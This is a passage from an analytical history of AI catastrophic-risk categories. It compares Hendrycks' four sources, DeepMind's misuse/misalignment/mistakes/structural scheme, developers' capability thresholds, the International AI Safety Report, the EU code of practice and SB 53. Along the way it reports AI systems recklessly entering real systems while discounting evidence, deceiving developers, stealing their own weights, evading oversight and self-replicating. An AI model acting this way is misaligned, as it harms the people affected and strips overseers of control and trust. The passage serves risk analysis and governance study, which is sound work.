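The section on evolutionary pressure draws on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). The argument begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build different models, base new ones on the most successful, and copy their rivals.

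The traits that spread may not be good for people. Hendrycks expects successful AIs to be "selfish", which in the overview means expanding their influence at humans' expense, intentionally or not. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. A charming AI may survive because its users object when someone tries to switch it off.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian when people direct it from above. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, which made dogs friendly and obedient, and thinks AIs are unlikely to become selfish even in a fierce race. Three biologists and AI scholars have since defended the worry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, under the name "evolvable AI". Boudry is unconvinced,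 and says in *What Does AI Want?* that AI wants "nothing much".

The comparison with dogs is a good reason to doubt that buyers would keep choosing AIs that disobey them. But breeders also produced guard dogs, which are gentle with their owners and dangerous to strangers, and an AI that breaks the law undetected may likewise suit its owner well. Breeders could see how a dog behaved, whereas a company may not know that its AI is deceiving it. How far selection favors selfish AIs therefore depends partly on how well AIs can deceive, which the overview covers under a different source of risk.

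### One disaster, three sources

The best test of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories is their short discussion of how the sources interact. In their example, a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security, somebody leaks its AI system, and people with malicious intent get hold of it. The resulting disaster comes from a race, a weak organization and malicious use together.

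*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes by calling the four sources "proximate causes", meaning the causes closest to the event. That describes the attackers in this example, but the race is the cause furthest from the disaster. The paper's introduction describes them better, as sources that "warrant intervention". A treaty could slow the race, an auditor could find the weak security, and the police could catch the attackers. The categories can overlap without harm when they are used to list places to intervene, but using them to count disasters would count this one three times.

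In the second example, a careless team in a race mistakes gains in ability for gains in safety. Development speeds up, competitors hurry to match it, and everyone has less time to learn how to control the systems. Because this is a loop, it makes little sense to ask which source came first. In the third example, an arms race puts AI in charge of more powerful weapons, which makes any loss of control deadlier.

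The stories also mix the sources, and those for malicious use and organizational risks could each illustrate the other category. The malicious use story, about an engineered virus, starts when a startup's biology model leaks. In the organizational risks story, executives overrule their chief risk officer and release a model that terrorists then use to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

### Is a race a source or a multiplier?

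One can test whether an AI race is a source of catastrophic risk by imagining a world without the other three sources, where nobody uses AI to do harm, every developer is careful, and every AI does what its operators want. A race is a source if it could still cause a catastrophe in that world, and a multiplier if it could only make the other three likelier or worse.

The race increases the risk from the leaked model, but no harm would occur without careless security and malicious people. An automated war requires both a race and a malfunction. Militaries would have little reason to let machines retaliate on their own if they weren't rivals, and the machines would have nothing to retaliate against without the false alarm.

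Other routes to catastrophe require no fault in any AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States goads China into a race to superintelligence, it could lose the race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or see the AI escape human control. The first two dangers come from the race itself, while an AI could also escape from a lone developer, though a race makes that more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such a war might start, with states sabotaging a rival's project by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

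Enfeeblement is harder to place. The overview lists it under the corporate race but largely attributes it to people handing tasks to AI "out of convenience", which they could do even if there were only one AI company. Competition would speed up the process and make it harder to reverse.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risks from *risk amplifiers*, which make all three more likely and more severe. The amplifiers are race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Race dynamics worsen misuse because dangerous abilities reach criminals before developers have secured them, misalignment because researchers have less time to work on alignment, and systemic risks because AI enters critical infrastructure before society can adapt.

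Treating competition as an amplifier of risk makes it easier to ask what controls its strength. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete intensely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse a drug, courts can award huge damages, and patients and doctors prefer proven medicines. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the danger, which arises where companies don't bear the consequences of their failures.

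Unpredictability is the clearest example on the list of a factor that amplifies other risks. In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent. Such a surprise harms nobody directly, but it means that safeguards arrive late.

Accidents don't fit neatly under misuse, misalignment or systemic risk. Grey and Segerie define them as unintentional failures that cause harm, such as the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. That error caused the loss directly, rather than by amplifying another risk. A similar bug in an AI controlling a power grid would be neither misuse nor misalignment, and it would be systemic only if the damage spread through other systems. However, harms such as enfeeblement and concentration of power are easier to place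 under systemic risks than under an AI race or malicious use.

| | 2022 list | 2023 overview | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Contributing factor | Source | Amplifier |
| Careless organizations | Contributing factor | Source | Amplifier |
| Enfeeblement | Hazard | Under the AI race | Systemic risk |
| Value lock-in | Hazard | Under malicious use | Systemic risk |
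| Power-seeking | Hazard | Under rogue AIs | Dangerous capability; part of misalignment |

If a race doubled the risk from each of the other sources, ending it would halve that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues could then be right that races are the most important cause, even if races only amplify the other sources and never cause a disaster directly.

Because the overview treats an AI race as its own source of risk, it also proposes remedies for it. These are safety regulation, international agreements and public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. A framework without this category can leave racing out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the overview but describes only two main pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI with goals that conflict with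 human interests.

### Later versions

The Center for AI Safety's *Risks from AI Overview*, a shorter version of the full overview, keeps the four headings but changes some of the definitions. The full overview says organizational accidents are especially likely without a strong safety culture, while the shorter version says they are especially likely if organizations "prioritize profits over safety". The full overview uses that phrase to describe the corporate race, so the change blurs the boundary between organizational accidents and the race that the examples of Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk were supposed to establish.

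Hendrycks's textbook chapter, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, has the same four categories. The 2023 abstract defined rogue AIs by the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans", but the chapter refers to systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks". Under the chapter's wording, a system could belong in the category well before anyone would call it superintelligent.

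The largest change came in 2025, when Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper concentrates on conflict between great powers and on rogue actors with access to AI hackers and virologists. It proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, which means that states strengthen their economies and militaries through AI. In 2023, Hendrycks had listed military and economic competition in AI as a source of catastrophe and warned that technological superiority doesn't guarantee national security. The two positions are compatible if deterrence can stop the most destabilizing projects while ordinary competition continues. But ordinary competition could also lead to autonomous weapons and an economy that runs without people, which the 2023 overview includes among the dangers of the race.

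## The working categories of AI developers

Hendrycks and colleagues named sources of risk that anyone could act on, including police officers and diplomats. An AI company acts mostly on its own models, and it needs categories that help it decide how to train, test and guard them, or whether to withhold them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposed such categories at Google DeepMind. Five of the eight people who wrote DeepMind's 2022 review of threat models worked on the paper, as did Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019.

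Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes the development of powerful AI systems by 2030 as plausible. Its plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Because waiting for the first such incident would be too dangerous, it calls for precautions before there is clear evidence of danger.

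### Who intends the harm, and who knows of it

| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm that its developer doesn't want | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer doesn't want | A hostile AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

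Each area groups routes to catastrophe that similar precautions would block. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals takes different precautions from protecting people against the model itself, so it matters whether the criminal or the model has bad intentions. Shah and colleagues avoided sorting routes by subject, such as cyberattacks, because one subject can require both kinds of precautions.

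*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that its areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would combine misuse and misalignment. The paper recommends combining the precautions for both in such cases. The scheme also works well for the stolen drone software that could fall under any of Critch and Russell's six types. That case counts as misuse because the terrorists use the software against its developer's wishes.

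Harm that the developer wants is harder to classify. If the head of an AI company orders its best model to help overthrow the government and the model obeys, the harm doesn't come from misalignment, since the model did what its developer intended. It counts as misuse only if one treats the company head as a rogue user of the company's own product. It isn't structural either, because a change in one person's behavior would have prevented it. Yet most respondents to the February 2026 survey of existential security researchers wanted more work on this kind of danger.

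Shah and colleagues develop precautions for misuse and misalignment only. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle mistakes, because testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit that such harm is unlikely partly because "severe" is a high bar. For AI mistakes, they suggest making models more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions automatically and releasing them in stages.

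The comparison with human mistakes is imperfect because many copies of one model could share a misconception and act on it in the same hour. Engineers learned from accidents that happened one at a time, in different places, to people who didn't all have the same misconception. Staged release would help only if the error shows up while few copies are running.

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for a different reason. They call them a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk may need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no single developer can create. Their technical work could still help indirectly, because if developers know how to train a model to follow an arbitrary rule, a government can require models to follow rules it could not otherwise enforce.

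### Mistake or misalignment?

Whether harm counts as a mistake or misalignment depends on what the AI knows. In Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid doesn't realize that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. The same outage would be misalignment if the AI had read the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway to meet a target for uninterrupted supply. In a third version, the record is in the AI's data, but training has taught the AI to give such warnings little weight.

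Something like the third version happened in 2026. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment but judged the behavior misaligned.

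On a narrow reading of the four-area scheme, harm that an AI causes unknowingly over a long series of actions is neither misalignment nor a mistake. Misalignment requires the AI to know that it is causing unintended harm, and a model that believes it is in a simulation doesn't know this. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a *short* sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, and breaking into a computer system usually takes many steps.

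In criminal law, the middle ground is recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and disregarding it without being sure that harm will follow. Shah and colleagues have no such category, but they compensate by defining "knowing" very broadly. They include "instinctive" biases that a model has learned, cases where training has led it to believe honestly that a harmful action is good, and harm that it makes no effort to hide. On this reading, a learned habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence is misalignment, as Anthropic concluded. But so is the third version of the power grid example, and so might be many failures that most people would call carelessness.

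It may be more useful to ask what would fix the behavior. A more capable model would notice sooner that the systems were real. If it then stopped, the earlier break-ins were mistakes, and better models will make fewer of them. If it continued, the problem is its goals, and greater ability makes it more dangerous. Anthropic found that the models noticed the evidence but discounted it, which points toward a problem with their goals, though four incidents are too few to settle the question.

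The people who set up the tests also made an error, but it fits none of the four areas, because the only mistakes they cover are an AI's. Hendrycks and colleagues would have put it under organizational risks. The practical answer is both to isolate the tests properly and to train the models to take such evidence seriously.

In the same month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior", a description that applies regardless of what the model knew.

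### From routes to capabilities

A company can't run an experiment to find out whether terrorists will use its next model to start a pandemic. It can test whether the model gives a novice useful help with dangerous biology. For this reason the large developers have built their binding procedures around capabilities, and they treat routes mainly as a way to decide which capabilities to test for. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the published policies of twelve developers, it listed thresholds of this kind first among their common elements. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

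Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, gives the clearest account of the method. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them. It calls this a *critical capability level*. A model that falls short of every such level counts as acceptable to release, because it shouldn't be able to contribute much to any of the paths.

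The reasoning uses the same arithmetic as the overlapping routes at the start of this history. If every one of the routes R₁ to Rₙ requires a capability C, then

P(R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ) ≤ P(C)

Suppose a company can think of twenty ways to cause a pandemic with its model, all of which need expert-level help with viruses, and it is 95 percent sure that the model can't give such help. The chance that any of the twenty happens through this model is then at most 5 percent, and adding ten more ways that need the same help doesn't raise that limit. Testing for that one ability covers the whole list, which is a large advantage over examining each way separately.

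The bound doesn't cover routes that don't need C, including routes nobody has foreseen. It also depends on the developer's tests, which may miss abilities that outsiders later find in the model. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the company can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability, and has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reached this point in September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

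A capability threshold applies regardless of who intends harm, so a single threshold can cover risks in more than one of the four areas. Hackers could misuse Astra's skill, or Astra could misuse it on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed an incident involving the company's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, describes precautions aimed mostly at the second danger. These include stricter isolation of training runs from the internet and monitoring of the models' activity, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

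Tying safeguards against misalignment to a capability can also leave gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered such safeguards. A model that hacked poorly but was very good at misleading the researchers who relied on it would not have triggered them. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework, and in late September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

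### What the companies track

The main documents besides Google DeepMind's are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. They share the categories of biology, chemistry and AI research, but few others.

| Capability | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
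| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No threshold |
| AI research and self-improvement | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes, "exploratory" | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold |
| Loss of control | A lower-level threshold for stealth | No tracked category | Yes, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |

Anthropic defines its two weapons thresholds by who would gain from a model's help. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons. The second covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world.

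Automating AI research differs from the other categories because it harms nobody directly. Google DeepMind calls it a cross-cutting risk factor that could heighten misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which makes it an amplifier in Grey and Segerie's sense. Developers' thresholds for it turn the older idea of a sudden takeoff into something to measure. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic would also count a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of it. In its example, computing power and better algorithms together normally yield a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

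Only the loss-of-control row deals directly with an AI that acts against its makers. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's threshold also requires that people rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets, so that its sabotage could permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained. Anthropic's own September incidents were serious but would be hard to fit under this threshold, and its policy has no cyber threshold that would cover them. The company says it handles other risks outside this policy.

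Anthropic's policy also covers a company head who wants to seize power, a case the four areas do not cover. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with it. Google DeepMind considers whether insiders could misuse the capabilities covered by its present thresholds and concludes that background checks and limits on access are enough.

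### What came and went after 2023

Developers have changed their treatment of manipulation more than that of any other category. OpenAI tracked "persuasion" in its first framework of 2023 and dropped it in 2025, saying it no longer met the criteria. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old critical threshold described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interests, and thezvi argued that the need for society to respond doesn't excuse the developer from responding too. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company still describes as exploratory. By 2026 OpenAI was assessing the risk again, but under a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers harmful manipulation and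 loss of control alongside cybersecurity and weapons.

Autonomy no longer has its own heading in Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's list. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, includes it as one of four domains, and OpenAI's first framework also tracked it. Google DeepMind's second version dealt with deceptive alignment instead, and in April 2026 the company merged misalignment with AI research in a single domain. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a set of research categories, which it studies without attaching binding thresholds. Developers now sell agents that work alone for long periods, so autonomy by itself probably no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary products.

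Some developers also give nuclear and radiological weapons less prominence than before. OpenAI moved them to its research categories in 2025. Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered them together with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic 2026, list of past versions), but its current table names only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind still includes all four.

### Routes without a threshold

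In the production web scenario, every company's management software could pass all of these tests, because it need not know any biology, break into anything or deceive anybody. The danger comes from how many companies use such software and how they compete, and a test of one model can't detect that. Structural risks appear in Google DeepMind's framework only as something that automated AI research might make worse.

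Some of the selection rules work against slow routes in particular. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment would be severe and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, irreversible. But it is excluded because nobody has a test that could show how much a particular model contributes to it. Requiring measurability makes sense for a procedure that has to end in a release decision, but excluding a route does not indicate how likely it is.

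Google DeepMind also considers speed, citing the slower pace of harm from manipulation as a reason against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but the argument is weaker for harms that people don't notice until late, as the gradual accounts predict.

Competition also affects the policies through release decisions. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' models already offer. Suppose one company releases a model that helps hackers and has weak safeguards, and four others have equally capable models. Each of the four can correctly reason that its own release adds little risk, so a rule that judges models one at a time would accept each release, even though together they contribute to the total risk. If any one of the four held back, that total would stay about the same, so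 the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of the race between developers. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve, and it promises to admit when the absolute risk is high. The policy has no threshold for a race, but the race determines how much Anthropic is willing to promise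 about each threshold it does have.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to describing a gradual route, because a system reaches it partly through the trust people place in it. A government could in principle track something similar, such as the share of its decisions that officials could still make without AI. However, Anthropic is looking for sabotage, which would not include an AI adviser giving such good advice that nobody learns to govern without it.

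## How governments and international bodies took up the categories

A company's safety policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it. From 2023 on, governments and international bodies published their own lists of AI dangers, at first to agree on their concerns and later to impose duties on developers. All the main official texts include misuse and loss of control, but only some include dangers that arise from interactions among many actors, often as background conditions.

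Several official categories resemble the researchers' categories, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone who thinks about a dangerous machine will distinguish misuse from malfunction. Shared authors, citations and copied wording are better evidence.

### The 2023 summit

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. To prepare for it, officials published a discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, about general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. It has three headings for risks:

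- *Societal harms*: a degraded information environment, disrupted labor markets, and bias.
- *Misuse*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and deliberate disinformation.
- *Loss of control*: people hand decisions to AI systems and cannot easily take them back, or AI systems actively work to increase their own influence.

The two forms of loss of control can occur together, and the paper notes that active AI systems would gain influence more easily once people had already handed over much of it.

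The paper's footnotes cite two forum posts for the claim that AI could steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Both posts, Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's post about the production web, had appeared within about the previous four years. On AI that seeks influence, the footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking and work by Shah and others at DeepMind. Christiano also sat on the eight-person panel that reviewed the paper, though the panel only offered comments.

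Hendrycks and colleagues had made the AI race a source of catastrophe a few months earlier, but the paper puts competition and market concentration among "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can aggravate many risks. It compares unsafe AI development to carbon emissions, because in both cases the company bears only part of the harm it causes. It also names an "overarching risk" that people will lose trust in AI and permanently forgo its benefits, which none of the researchers' frameworks made a category.

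GO-Science, the UK government's science office, drew on more than 50 experts between April and September that year, and a minister told Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of stakeholders before the summit. These consultations gave researchers many chances to influence officials, but they don't show which researchers succeeded.

At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It names two dangers from the most capable models, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says that AI may amplify disinformation. It warns that the harm could be "serious, even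 catastrophic", but gives no figure for deaths or damage.

The discussion paper had placed societal harms beside misuse and loss of control, but the declaration puts fairness, bias and privacy in an earlier paragraph about AI in daily life. It doesn't mention competition between developers or states. It divides harm into deliberate and unintentional, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to a similar division in 2019 because it hides the incentives behind both. The declaration doesn't explain why it leaves out competition, but rival countries may have found it easier to agree about criminals and faulty machines than about their own rivalry.

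### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, was the work of 96 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three groups of risks but included less in them.

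| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
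| Systemic risks | Labor market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labor market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement broader assessments, including that of a new UN scientific panel on AI. Human autonomy, the new entry, means people's capacity to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. Its section covers weakened critical thinking, uncritical trust in automated systems, and dependence on AI companions.

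The 2026 edition also narrowed loss of control. The British paper had treated handing over control and losing it to an active AI as two parts of one problem. Bengio and colleagues call these *passive* and *active* loss of control, and their section covers only the active kind. The passive kind gets a footnote, a glossary entry and partial treatment under human autonomy. Yet Kasirzadeh, Raymond Douglas (a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*) and David Duvenaud, who had all written about such gradual routes, belonged to the 2026 writing group. Shared authorship can therefore show that a report's writers knew of an idea, but not how much space they gave it.

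There are other links to the earlier frameworks. Mantas Mazeika, who helped write the overview of four sources, was in the writing group for the 2025 edition. Stuart Russell was a senior adviser to both editions, and Hendrycks and Dafoe reviewed the second informally. Bengio and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues on the motives that might lead someone to direct an AI to undermine human control, and cite Critch and Russell's taxonomy among several works that consider human extinction plausible. These citations show that the writers used both frameworks as evidence about loss of control, but not that the three headings came from either.

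The evidence is better for DeepMind's two technical causes, which reappear as "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". For goal misgeneralisation, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that six of the eight people behind DeepMind's review helped write. They also describe an experiment that Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, helped to run, in which an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be.

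### Loss of control as a malfunction

Loss of control fits poorly under malfunctions. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. But they also write that an AI might undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to, whether out of malice or because that person thinks humans should have less control. People who grow attached to AI systems might also remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. These cases closely resemble the voluntary releases in Sotala's 2018 list. An AI that escapes on its maker's orders is working as intended, so it hasn't malfunctioned under the glossary's definition. It belongs under malicious use if the maker wanted to cause harm, but it has no clear category if the maker meant well.

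According to Bengio and colleagues, such a scenario would require an AI system to have the *capabilities* to undermine human control, a *propensity* to use them harmfully, and a *deployment environment* that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities than a system that can rent computing power and copy files.

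This is a conjunctive argument, as the top of Sotala's fault tree was. In an invented example, AI systems have a 50 percent chance of gaining the capabilities. If they do, there is a 40 percent chance that some will be inclined to use them against people, and if that happens too, a 50 percent chance that one gets the opportunity. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Discovering more ways for a system to become misaligned can raise only the 40 percent figure, and even if that reached 100 percent, the chance of all three would be 25 percent. The long lists of the 2010s mostly described ways of meeting one or another of these conditions.

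The 2026 edition counts an outcome as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it sets no number of deaths. Experts disagreed about how likely such an outcome was, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause it.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behavior, organizations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives the term almost the opposite meaning, using it for risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's wide use or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and their effects must be able to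 spread at scale.

The Act's duties fall on companies that provide models, and its definition of "systemic" follows from that. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The International Report does not regulate anyone, so it could include harms that no single model causes. The same event can therefore count as systemic in one text and not in the other.

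| Case | International Report, 2026 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make a virus with a model's help | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Many office workers lose their jobs to AI | Systemic risk | Not among the listed risks |
| Companies automate under competitive pressure until people lose their influence | Closest to systemic risk | Hard to place, because no one model causes it |

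Neither meaning quite matches the one in finance, where a systemic risk is the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The closest match was the entry on single points of failure in the 2025 edition of the International Report. If hospitals and banks all relied on the same few AI systems, a single bug could disrupt them together. The 2026 edition no longer has a section on this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "systemic" much as the International Report does.

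One passage in the Act does borrow directly from the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement that diplomats had agreed on. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act about a month after the Bletchley summit. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the binding law, say that "international approaches" have drawn attention to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second quotation repeats the Declaration's wording exactly.

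### The European code of practice

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 after a drafting process open to about a thousand participants. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: a model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such weapons or materials, or makes the result much worse.
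- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The entry on loss of control lists possible origins, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. These were technical terms in a small research field in 2022, when DeepMind's team used several of them to sort threat models.

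The shared authorship is well documented. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the International Report's 2025 edition, was one of its vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. But another group, under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, handled risk assessment, so the shared members don't prove that the International Report supplied the list. The same people worked with two incompatible meanings of "systemic", and the 2026 edition warns readers about the difference.

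An early draft of the code also listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version mentions discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power only as examples that companies should consider when they look for further systemic risks. Companies have to do less about these than about the four named risks, and can more easily conclude that their own model doesn't pose them.

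Law also influenced companies, as when OpenAI resumed assessing manipulation. According to Bengio and colleagues, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

### California's threshold of fifty people

California was the first of these jurisdictions to set a numerical threshold for catastrophe. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*.

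A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
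- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is far lower than those in the research literature. Sotala had required ten million deaths for a global catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe is worse still. A low threshold is useful in a law because a regulator can act on an incident that kills 60 people but could not enforce a rule that applied only after extinction. However, a "catastrophic" risk under SB 53 may be far from existential, and humanity could permanently lose its influence without any incident that meets the threshold.

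Each part of the definition excludes some cases. The second condition requires the model to act without human oversight, so an attack on a power grid that a criminal directs at every step would count only if it met one of the other two. The European code would cover that attack because it applies to models that *enable* attacks. The definition also excludes an AI whose bad medical advice kills one person in each of 60 towns, because the deaths do not come from a single incident and the model meets none of the three conditions. The law also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, so a developer is not responsible when its model repeats a textbook.

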